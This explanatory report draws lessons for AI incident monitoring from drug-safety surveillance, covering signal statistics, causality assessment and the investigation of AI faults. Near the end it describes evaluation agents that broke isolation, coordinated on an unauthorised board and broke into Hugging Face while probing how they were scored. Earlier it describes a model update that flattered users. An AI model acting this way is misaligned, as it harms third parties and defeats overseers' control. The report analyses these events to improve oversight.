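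UMC's rule has a built-in minimum number of reports. According to R Documentation's *Information component*, a guide to a statistical software package, the lower end cannot exceed 0 unless there are more than three reports. The formula in the same guide gives a slightly lower minimum, since three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.34, though two are never enough.

A flag is still only weak evidence that the drug caused the reaction. *Vigicaen* (Dolladille and Chrétien, 2026), which describes software for analysing VigiBase, explains that these statistics estimate how unlikely it is that chance alone produced the number of reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 1,203,070 statistical flags in VigiBase at the end of 2025, or 16% of all drug-reaction pairs, even though they required at least five reports for each flag. One analyst working full time and spending ten minutes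 on each flag would need about a hundred years to review them all.

### How well the statistics find real harms

Which statistic an organisation uses seems to matter less than where it sets the threshold. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* summarises several comparisons that found the main methods broadly similar. PROTECT, a European research consortium, reached much the same view. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT advised organisations to choose a statistic mainly for ease of use and interpretation, and to set the threshold according to how early they want a warning and how many flags they can review.

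*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison of signal-detection methods across databases run by national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. No method was consistently the best, and settings that caught more of the true signals often produced a larger share of false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real, also fell over a drug's life, partly because reports accumulated from more varied patients and uses.

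In *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, Bate, Lindquist and colleagues (1998) tested their method on old reports in the WHO database. They found that it would have picked up the link between captopril, a blood-pressure drug, and coughing at an early stage. They also ran it on one quarterly update, where it flagged 1,004 drug-reaction pairs. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those 307 involved new drugs. Only 12 of the 53 were missing from the standard reference works and a bulletin on drug reactions, and an authority would want to look at those 12 first.

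### Ranking the flags

UMC now ranks pairs with a statistical model called vigiRank, which looks at the quality of the reports as well as their number. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, list what goes into the score:

- whether the pair appears more often than expected
- how many reports are nearly complete, with a vigiGrade score of at least 0.9
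- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of the case
- how many countries report the pair more often than expected

The model gives each item a weight and converts the sum into a score between 0.011 and 0.34. An invented pair in the paper scores 0.19. It has eight reports, of which three are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account, and four countries show an excess of reports. A pair with only an excess of reports scores 0.023.

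UMC researchers first tested vigiRank on old data, using 264 historical signals and 5,280 pairs with no known link. Given one random pair from each group, vigiRank would rank the real signal higher 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the information component. The improvement was fairly small, and only new data could show whether vigiRank would also do better in daily work.

In May 2014, Caster and colleagues applied vigiRank to pairs of new drugs and serious reactions with no more than 30 reports. Staff reviewed these pairs from the highest score down, and experts examined the most interesting ones in depth. The researchers compared the results with UMC's records from 2009 to 2013, when staff reviewed similar pairs as soon as the information component crossed its threshold.

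| | Information component, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 1,592 | 194 |
| Pairs that experts examined in depth | 215 | 18 |
| Signals | 19 (1.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| Pairs assessed per signal | 84 | 32 |

The difference is statistically significant, and cutting the work per signal by more than half would matter to any authority with few staff. But the vigiRank result is based on six signals, and the comparison was not randomised. UMC had changed its staff and its way of working between the two periods, and the vigiRank team read only the top of a ranked list, while the earlier team had read everything above a threshold. Caster and colleagues, who work at UMC, doubt that the staff changes explain the result but call for independent verification. Even with vigiRank, 97% of the pairs that staff assessed did not become signals.

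A new AI pool could not simply copy UMC's weights, because UMC estimated them from past drug signals. Until the pool had confirmed enough AI signals to estimate its own weights, it could rank faults by simple rules. For example, it could rank a fault with detailed reports from four countries above one with bare reports from a single country.

### What can distort the count

The most basic limitation of disproportionality analysis is that none of these statistics accounts for how many people took the drug. The analysis can therefore show which reactions are reported unusually often for a drug, but not how dangerous the drug is. The 12 reports in the example could come from 10,000 users or 10 million, and the information component would be 2.32 either way. It would also hardly change if a manufacturing fault tripled the rate of every side effect, because each reaction would still make up the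 same share of the drug's reports.

*Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) lists missing exposure data, under-reporting, biased reporting and duplicate reports as known weaknesses of these databases, but adds that no other source covers as wide a range of reactions.

Publicity can create an excess of reports that the drug itself did not cause. If a newspaper links a drug to memory loss, patients who would otherwise have blamed their age may report it, and the count rises. Lawsuits may have the same effect. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that tumours of the digestive system have made up a larger share of lawyers' reports to VigiBase since 2015, and suggest that litigation over particular drugs may be the reason. Analysts can check the dates and countries of the reports, because a surge that starts in one country the day after a broadcast is weaker evidence of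 a side effect than a slow rise in several countries.

Heavy reporting of one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect known as masking. Suppose the invented database receives 200,000 reports about a new vaccine, of which 10,000 mention the same reaction. The reaction now appears in 11,000 of 1,200,000 reports, so the expected count for the drug rises from 2 to 18.3. The drug still has 12 reports of the reaction, but its information component falls from 2.32 to −0.59, and the flag disappears.

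COVID-19 vaccines made this a practical concern. They accounted for more than 10% of VigiBase cases by July 2022, according to *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator* (2024). At the end of 2025, the share was 13.9%. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed those reports before they calculated their flags. In the example, removing the vaccine's reports would bring the information component back to 2.32.

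Duplicates can also create flags. If two patients have the reaction, which is the number expected, but each case enters the database four times, the count is eight and the drug-reaction pair crosses UMC's threshold.

Searching part of the database can reveal signals that a search of the whole misses. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes UMC's separate search of children's reports, which found eight signals. Five, including one for the epilepsy drug levetiracetam, were also relevant to adults, yet none of the five had shown an excess of reports in the full database. PROTECT likewise found that calculating the statistics separately for each age group or country worked better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure.

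### When one model dominates the reports

Drug databases work well for comparisons because no single drug dominates them, but a single model may dominate an AI pool. Suppose Model M accounts for 60% of all reports in the pool. If *n* reports mention a particular harm, the expected number for Model M is 0.6*n*, and the observed number cannot be more than *n*. The ratio of observed to expected therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, and the information component stays below log₂ 1.67, or 0.74, however harmful the model is.

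A share of 60% is plausible for chatbots. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the share of chatbot users who used OpenAI's products fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because they count users rather than reports and cover several models. With a share of 80%, the information component could not exceed 0.32. For comparison, all COVID-19 vaccines together make up 13.9% of VigiBase, which would still allow a value of up to 2.8.

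The ceiling delays a flag but does not prevent one. If every report of a new harm concerns Model M, it takes 20 reports for the lower end of the interval to rise above 0, compared with three for a rarely used model. The method would therefore be slowest to flag the model that could hurt the most people.

The proportional reporting ratio has no such ceiling, because it leaves Model M out of the comparison group. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 reports, 6,000 of them about Model M, and 95 of the 100 reports concerning a wrong dose of medicine are about Model M. The information component is only 0.66, but the proportional reporting ratio is 12.7.

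Switching to the other statistic is therefore an easy first step, but it leaves two problems. The 12.7 figure depends on just five wrong-dose reports about other models, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 31. The comparison may also be unfair. If the other 40% of reports are mostly about face recognition and driverless cars, they will contain few wrong doses however well Model M handles medical questions. Comparing Model M only with other chatbots that people ask about medicines would be fairer, but might leave hardly any reports to compare.

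### Comparing a model with itself

Analysts can get around this by comparing one language, version or deployer of Model M with the rest. Here is the same invented pool, narrowed in steps.

| Group | Share of the reports compared | Wrong-dose reports in the group | Expected | Proportional reporting ratio | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, among all models | 6,000 of 10,000 | 95 of 100 | 60 | 12.7 | 0.66 |
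| Language L, within Model M | 300 of 6,000 | 24 of 95 | 4.75 | 6.4 | 2.22 |
| Version 2.1, within Model M in Language L | 100 of 300 | 20 of 24 | 8 | 10.0 | 1.27 |
| The pharmacy chain, within version 2.1 in Language L | 50 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The excess is concentrated in Language L and in version 2.1. Within that version, the pharmacy chain has no more than its share of the reports, so its instructions to the model are probably not the cause. Other companies that use version 2.1 in Language L should therefore hear about the problem too. For a relying state, language is likely to be the most useful of these comparisons, because the foreign institute may not have tested the model in the language that the state's citizens speak.

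Comparisons between versions can mislead because a new version replaces an old one, so a news story from the same week can look like a fault in the update. Who reports also differs between languages. If hospitals in Country A report wrong doses conscientiously and hospitals elsewhere do not, Language L will look worse than it is. Narrower groups contain fewer reports and require more comparisons. With 50 languages, three versions and 1,000 kinds of error, there are 150,000 comparisons. If 2.5% of them crossed the threshold by chance, there would be 3,750 false flags.

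Comparing a model's versions and languages with each other also cannot reveal a fault that affects them all equally. The pool needs exposure data to detect such a fault and to estimate how common any harm is. A developer that runs its own model can take these data from its logs. Suppose Company D reports that Model M handled 200,000 conversations about medicines in Language L and 14.2 million in other languages. The 24 wrong-dose reports in Language L are then 120 per million conversations, compared with 5 per million elsewhere, a ratio of 24. The proportional reporting ratio was only 6.4 because Model M receives more reports of every kind per conversation in Language L.

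Exposure data would help more than the other available remedies. Developers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, but the pool could accept rounded numbers and show them only to the authorities. The figures would have to count the relevant kind of use, because the total number of Model M's users is a poor guide to how many ask for a child's dose. Even with exposure data, the authorities could calculate only a rate of reports, not a rate of harm, because some harm would still go unreported.

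### Estimating whether a harm is growing

Two papers from 2026 try to infer trends without such a pool. They share three authors, including Sean McGregor of the group behind the AI Incident Database, so they don't independently support each other. Both start from the problem that the number of recorded incidents can rise without an increase in harm per use.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* begins with a precisely worded question: among a certain group exposed to a certain risk, how many harmful events happen in a given period? For the paracetamol case, an authority might ask in how many conversations per month Model M recommends more than the maximum dose, among those in Language L where a parent asks about a child's medicine. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. The paper ranks the evidence for each estimate:

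1. direct measurement by an authoritative source
2. a combination of partial sources
3. a range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The analyst divides estimated harm by estimated exposure and assigns the trend to one of four categories. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
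|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure is falling** | Concentrating: protect those still affected | Receding: continue current measures |

If the data are too uncertain to show the direction of either trend, the paper calls the harm unclassifiable.

Its main example is chatbots and self-harm in the United States. The researchers wanted to estimate how many conversations per year involve a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. No authority measures this, so they combined several sources. From user numbers and web traffic, they estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots in a given week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit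 signs of possible suicidal planning, and had published how often its models responded well. From this the researchers put the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations where users sought support | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
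| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell while the total rose, so the paper classifies the trend as mitigating. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly drew random values within those margins. The mitigating classification received 58.6% of the weight, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%.

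Raw counts from press-based databases would have given a very different picture, suggesting that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and the OECD's monitor had 8 and 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's list, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

However, the classification is less certain than it appears, because the improvement comes entirely from one company's figures about itself. The researchers estimate that nothing improved for the first 19 months. The whole decline dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and the idea that other companies' chatbots improved at the same time is a guess. Companion chatbots popular with teenagers may behave differently, according to the paper. The paper also counts bad responses, and nobody knows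 how many led to an injury. A health ministry could reasonably use the result to justify demanding the same figures from other developers, but not to justify being less vigilant.

The method fails for some harms. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unrecorded. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the general population as the exposed group, although they needed the number of people fraudsters targeted.

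### Phases borrowed from public health

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat a type of AI harm more like an epidemic. During COVID-19, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, and many used phases to decide which measures to take. Abraham and colleagues propose six for AI:

1. no evidence that the harm has occurred
2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
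4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning that the rate is high and stable
5. endemic and mitigated, with a lower rate and less severe harm
6. rare and mitigated

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. To determine the phase, the researchers take incidents from the AI Incident Database and adjust the numbers for late reporting, exposure and media attention. They then use statistical software to look for points where the adjusted rate changes.

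The test used self-driving cars, for which official figures exist. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports, contained 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. If press-based data were good enough, they should produce roughly the same phases as California's collision reports.

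From January 2019, the two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The software found five turning points in the official data and three in the press-based data, and only two coincided.

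Part of this disagreement was inevitable. California recorded at least one collision every month, so a month with no press reports could never match. The sources also differ in coverage, since the press-based series includes incidents outside California and some with Tesla cars that a human was supervising, while the official one includes bumps too minor for the press to report. (The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its dates span only 74.) Even so, the result gives any state strong reason to be cautious about using news databases to decide whether a harm is growing.

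Abraham and colleagues use mileage data to illustrate why exposure matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that growing use, not declining safety, explains the incidents. They may well be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate per mile.

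Because the software failed, the researchers argue that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show how this might work, they read the press-based incidents themselves and conclude that the risk in California changed with Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Their account is convincing, but it hardly tests the idea, because the industry's history was already public. A better test would give several expert panels the incident reports for a less familiar technology and compare their conclusions with official figures they had not seen.

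Deepfakes, their other example, have no official figures. The researchers used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they counted how many users of GitHub, a site where programmers share software, had bookmarked eight deepfake tools. They used Google searches to measure media attention. After adjusting for both, the software found that the rate rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when the researchers varied their assumptions. This supports the calculation but not the use of bookmarks to measure exposure, since programmers' interest in a tool may have little to do with how many fakes people make with it.

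Choosing the phase depends on judgement. Under the full scheme, deepfakes since 2022 are "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. The choice matters because each phase is supposed to lead to different policies. They also describe how quickly such a verdict can spread. Four days after a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian reported on the post as a study.

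California's rules for self-driving cars are a more practical model than either paper's method, because they require both a count of harms and a measure of use. A relying state could ask chatbot developers for both figures, broken down by version and language. It could not get them for deepfake tools that anonymous users download and copy, so for those tools it would have to use surveys and reports from victims.

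## Establishing whether the product caused the harm

Once the statistics have flagged a possible link between a product and a harm, the signal team at Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) and outside clinical experts read the reports to judge whether the product may have caused the harm. UMC's *Clinical assessment* describes a set of categories for judging a single report and, for a series of reports, the criteria that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965 for deciding whether an association is causal.

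AI incident monitoring has no equivalent of the tests used to judge whether a medicine caused harm. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's "digital champion" at the European Commission, told a summit in New Delhi that such monitoring lacks any notion of causality (Business Standard, 2026). But several of the tests could be adapted for AI, and one or two of the AI versions would work better than the originals.

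### Judging a single report

An assessor mainly checks whether the reaction followed the drug at a believable interval, faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, and came back when the patient restarted it, and whether an illness or another drug could explain the reaction. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sorts cases into six categories based on these checks.

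| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | None among the patient's illnesses and other drugs | Stopping had the expected effect; a restart confirms it if necessary. The reaction must also be specific and well recognised |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Stopping had a reasonable effect; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | At least one could explain the reaction | Effect of stopping may be unknown or unclear |
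| Unlikely | Improbable | Plausible | Not decisive |
| Conditional | More data needed, and someone is seeking or examining them | | |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, and nobody can add to it | | |

The assessor starts with "possible" or "probable", based on a first impression, then checks the criteria and moves up or down a step if the case doesn't fit them. For the woman whose lungs became inflamed while she was on methotrexate, the assessor might start with "probable" if her breathing improved after she stopped the drug and tests ruled out infection. But rheumatoid arthritis can also inflame the lungs, and if her doctor gave her steroids the day she stopped methotrexate, the steroids could explain the improvement. The assessor would then lower the rating to "possible".

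Few reports reach "certain", partly because doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a drug again when it may have harmed them. UMC also warns that the categories can't prove a link or measure how likely it is. They are meant to reduce disagreement between assessors, but assessors still disagree a good deal. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues) describes a study at the US Food and Drug Administration in which three experts classified the same reports. Even with the categories merged into two groups, "possible" or stronger and everything else, all three agreed on only 61% of reports. If each had put 80% of reports in the first group at random, all three would have agreed on 52%.

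### One signal from flag to label

Nintedanib slows the scarring of the lungs in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a rare disease that typically kills within two to five years of diagnosis. European and American regulators approved it in 2014, after fewer than 1,000 patients had taken it in the main trials. In December 2018, UMC's vigiRank screening of VigiBase flagged the combination of nintedanib and "colitis", an inflammation of the large intestine. Chandler (2019) describes UMC's follow-up in *Nintedanib and ischaemic colitis*.

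Of the 25 reports, some described ischaemic colitis, in which the bowel gets too little blood, some described inflammatory types, and others gave no type. Chandler, who worked at UMC, looked at the ischaemic kind because nintedanib blocks the receptors for VEGF, a protein that helps to maintain blood vessels. Only one of the 25 reports had enough detail to be included. A search for related MedDRA terms, such as "intestinal ischaemia", found nine more cases, so the final series had ten cases from five countries.

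The timing was plausible but varied widely, with the illness beginning between three days and five months after treatment started. One report shows why assessors read the written account as well as the coded fields. A 56-year-old woman with lung cancer took nintedanib for 20 days, and by day 25 part of her large intestine had died. The report lists docetaxel, a cancer drug, as a second suspect, but according to the written account she started it about a month after the event, so it can't have been the cause.

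Most of the other reports came without a written account, because the sending countries had not entered one in VigiBase. The published case table has no column for what happened after patients stopped the drug, and it mentions no restarts. The best evidence about stopping comes from a 57-year-old man whose scan, 16 days after his last dose, no longer showed the obstruction suspected when he entered hospital. The doctor running his trial blamed the drug. There were also other possible explanations for the cases, since most patients were old, two were taking corticosteroids and two had high blood fats. Chandler counts four deaths, not including a fifth patient who died of respiratory failure.

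Chandler then applied five of Bradford Hill's criteria:

- **Strength:** VigiBase held six reports of "colitis ischaemic" where 1.56 would be expected.
- **Specificity:** The excess appeared under several terms for poor blood supply to the bowel and its consequences.
- **Consistency:** Similar cases came from several countries.
- **Plausibility:** Blocking VEGF made small blood vessels in the intestines of mice shrink away.
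- **Analogy:** Other drugs that block VEGF also had more reports of ischaemic colitis than expected.

The first two are weaker than they look. The excess for the whole group of terms was clearer than for "colitis ischaemic" alone, but perforation of the bowel contributed much of it, and the label already warned of perforation. There was also some contrary evidence from a study of ten patients, designed to explain the diarrhoea that such drugs cause, which found no sign of poor blood supply in any patient's lower bowel. In June 2019, Chandler concluded that there was a "reasonable possibility" that nintedanib can cause ischaemic colitis. She suggested adding the condition to the label and telling doctors to rule it out before treating a patient's diarrhoea with loperamide, which could mask it.

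By then European regulators had already acted on a related finding. Nintedanib's manufacturer had searched its own files for non-infectious colitis for a periodic report covering the year to October 2018. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* (2019), dated 29 May, reports that the search found many cases. In some of them, the colitis had faded when patients stopped the drug and returned when they restarted it. UMC's series lacked this restart evidence. The agency added "colitis" to the label as an uncommon reaction, affecting between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 patients.

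The two reviews probably included some of the same patients, so they may not independently confirm each other. Six of the ten people in UMC's series had been in clinical trials or other studies, and reports from studies usually pass through the manufacturer.

WHO published the signal in December 2019. Malaysia's regulator, NPRA, heard of it from the manufacturer in February 2020. NPRA's *Nintedanib* says the country's database then held 36 reports about the drug, none of them of ischaemic colitis. Malaysia could not have found this harm from its own reports alone. The European label now warns of ischaemic colitis, including fatal cases, and doctors are to stop the drug permanently except in rare circumstances, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics*. UMC's signal may have led to that warning, but the manufacturer was looking at the same problem, so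 the timing doesn't prove it.

### What health records add

Case reports cover only people who were harmed. Insurance claims and electronic patient records also cover people who took the drug and stayed well, and people who fell ill without taking it, so researchers can compare how often people fall ill with and without the drug. *Interplay of Spontaneous Reporting and Longitudinal Healthcare Databases for Signal Management* (Crisafulli, Bate and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which this changed the conclusion.

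There were surprisingly many reports of bleeding among patients taking dabigatran, a blood thinner. The US Sentinel System, which draws on American health records, found no significantly higher rate than with warfarin, an older blood thinner that also causes bleeding. Another study in Sentinel followed more than a million new users of the newer blood thinners. Women on rivaroxaban were 19% to 34% more likely to need surgery for severe uterine bleeding, depending on the comparison drug, and the finding contributed to a label change for the whole class. Such studies take longer than reviewing case reports, which analysts can often do within days or weeks. Health records arrive months late and take further weeks or months to analyse.

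The records added less for nintedanib. Chandler (2020), in *Nintedanib and ischemic colitis*, used American insurance claims and found 56.74 cases of colitis per 1,000 patients per year in one insurer's data, but too few people took the drug to count ischaemic colitis separately. Chandler treats the rate as evidence of a strong association, but it shows little without a rate among similar patients not taking the drug. Patients on pirfenidone, the other drug for the disease, would have been an obvious comparison, since Chandler found no significant difference between the two groups. Crisafulli and colleagues, who include Chandler, present the study as a success for combining both kinds of data.

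### Rerunning a conversation

For AI, the closest equivalent to restarting a drug is giving the same system the same input again, but this endangers nobody. An investigator can repeat the mother's question about paracetamol a thousand times, changing one detail each time. A doctor might be able to restart a drug only once, in one patient, and usually shouldn't.

The rerun has to use the same model version, deployer's instructions, earlier conversation, randomness settings and tool results as the original. If the assistant searched the web, the pages may have changed since. A product dictionary can identify the version in use on 3 March, but nobody can rerun that version if the developer has deleted it. Developers would therefore have to keep retired versions in working order for some fixed period, as well as the logs.

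A language model can give different answers even under identical conditions, because it usually selects each word by a weighted random draw. If the assistant recommends the wrong dose in 1 of 50 runs, a single rerun will miss the fault 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs 149 runs, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A developer that "could not reproduce" a complaint should therefore have to disclose how many times it tried. Turning the randomness down makes answers more repeatable, but then the test no longer matches the system the mother used.

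### Withdrawing an update

Restoring an earlier version of a model is like stopping a drug for every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

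The onset soon after the update and the return to the old version suggest that the update caused the flattery. The evidence is imperfect, however, because OpenAI changed the instructions a day before it rolled back the model, so any improvement on Sunday night was not due to the rollback. OpenAI could have tested the cause better by restoring the old version first for a random half of users and comparing the two halves. But this would have left the other half with the faulty model for longer, which would be hard to defend if the fault were dangerous.

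A rollback also doesn't show which part of an update was at fault. OpenAI had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early view was that together they may have caused the flattery. It particularly suspected a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. To confirm this, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change. Outsiders who saw the flattery still had to rely on OpenAI to explain its cause.

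OpenAI had also compared the old and new versions before the full release, and the small group of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Developers can assign users to versions at random, which is a stronger design than any comparison of health records. But random assignment won't reveal the harm if developers measure only whether users are pleased and the harm comes from pleasing them.

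### Testing the paracetamol case

In the case of the girl who received an overdose, an investigator has to establish both that the assistant tends to give the dangerous advice and that the advice led to her illness, but reruns can test only the first.

The second link needs ordinary medical evidence. The girl vomited, but so do many children with the kinds of infections that parents treat with paracetamol. A blood test can show whether she had too much of the drug. Three 30 ml doses would contain 2,160 mg, three times her daily maximum, and would leave 90 ml missing from the bottle. The investigator would also ask whether the mother read the advice before the first dose and whether anyone else had given the girl medicine. If all this fits, "probable" is a fair rating on UMC's scale.

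To locate the fault, the investigator changes one part of the system at a time. The numbers here are invented.

| Test | Wrong dose in 200 runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun: Model M 2.1, Language L, the pharmacy chain's instructions | 46 | The fault is repeatable |
| Without the chain's instructions | 44 | The instructions are not the cause |
| The same question in English | 0 | The fault depends on the language |
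| The previous version, 2.0 | 2 | The update made the fault far more common |
| With a dose calculator connected | 1 | The chain could have prevented most of the errors |

The fault is mainly in the model, as the pattern of reports in the pool had suggested. If the wrong doses had disappeared without the chain's instructions, the chain would have been the first place to look. By the rule of 3, the zero for English does not rule out a true rate of 1.5%.

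The last row of the table involves failures by two companies. Company D supplied a model that confused a daily maximum with a single dose, and the pharmacy chain sold it to parents without a calculator. Removing either failure would probably have protected the girl. A case report should be able to name both, and a shared pool should let the courts divide the liability.

Investigators can see misuse by the user in the conversation. The mother gave the right age and weight and asked an ordinary question. If she had typed 72 kg instead of 12, the investigator would rerun the question with the correct weight, and a safe answer would suggest that her typing error caused the unsafe one. The case should still stay open, because parents make typing errors and an assistant that accepts a weight of 72 kg for a two-year-old has a design fault. Deliberate misuse, such as disguising a request for a poisonous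 dose as a question about a child, is different, but the pool should still record how easily the assistant complied.

Country A could also use health records to compare hospital admissions with the number expected from background rates, as Crisafulli and colleagues describe for events after vaccination. Suppose six young children would normally be admitted with a paracetamol overdose in the weeks when version 2.1 was in use, and 15 were. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one in 700 such periods. This method doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it would miss the fault if only a few parents used the assistant. It also couldn't distinguish the assistant's effect from that of, say, a new syrup with a confusing label.

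### What the Hugging Face investigations needed

Reruns are much harder when the system is a group of agents acting on the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and took steps to contain them.

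On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations published their own findings: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack.

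Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but counting the agents and reconstructing their exchanges required OpenAI's records. OpenAI gave outsiders access to its systems voluntarily, so it could decide how much access to give, and a state relying on the evidence would have had no right to see any of those records.

METR concluded that the attack seemed to come mainly from agents trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, more than from agents trying to steal the answers. This caution is sensible because investigators can read what an agent wrote while it worked, but that text may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to understand the scoring. A rerun could help to establish the motive, but investigators would need a sealed copy of the evaluation, the agents'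 shared board and the targets, and 1,200 agents that influence one another may not behave the same way twice.

GovAI acknowledges that these investigations produced concrete lessons, but calls them limited and says their scope left important questions open. Its September 2026 brief argues that reporting duties achieve little unless someone independent then finds out what went wrong. The case supports this. Californian officials did not regard the incident as reportable. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the rules there do not require an outside investigation or oblige a developer to share the lessons routinely with its competitors, so even a fully correct notification could have taught other developers nothing.

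GovAI wants to make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to produce a plan to fix the failure, and someone would check that they carried it out. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly proposes an independent board to look for the root cause of significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists preventing repeat failures and evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident information, and both depend on knowing the cause.

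The most practical objection is the workload. Few people outside the developers can analyse tens of thousands of agents' messages, and a board that investigated every report would never finish. Medicines centres manage by filtering. UMC, for example, passes only the most interesting drug-reaction pairs to experts. An AI board could similarly reserve full investigations for severe harm, repeated faults and near misses where only luck prevented harm.

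Developers can also object that logs contain trade secrets and their customers' private conversations. Investigators could address much of this concern by working on the developer's premises, removing personal details and publishing their conclusions without the underlying records. But the investigation would be independent only if the developer had no control over those conclusions.

Security is harder. A detailed account of how agents got into a company's systems may help the next attacker, and a board that stores such accounts from many developers becomes a target. Delaying publication until the weakness is fixed reduces the first risk. But the more detail the board withholds, the less other developers can learn, and foreign authorities are likely to be among the first refused access.

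The rules for investigating international air crashes offer relying states a partial precedent. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, but the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based, may take part. A country whose citizens were killed or seriously injured may send an expert. Under a similar rule for AI, Country A could send an expert to observe the tests on Model M in Country B and see the results that concern Language L. The expert could at least ask for a rerun in Language L, which the original evaluation had left out.

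## Passing the warning on and deciding what to do

Once reviewers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) conclude that a medicine may cause a harm, they have to tell the authorities that can act on it. UMC's *Communicating signals* explains that each signal goes first to the national centres, through a program called VigiLyze. If only one company is responsible for the drug, UMC tells that company too. Everyone else reads about the signal later, in the *WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter* or a scientific journal. UMC's *Signal library* contains all the signals published in the newsletter since 2012.

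Few warnings reach this stage, and Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Annual report July 2021–June 2022* records 14 signals in a year. Each signal comes with its data and arguments, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *General information on signals in WHO Pharmaceuticals Newsletter*, so a national centre can check the reasoning and disagree with it.

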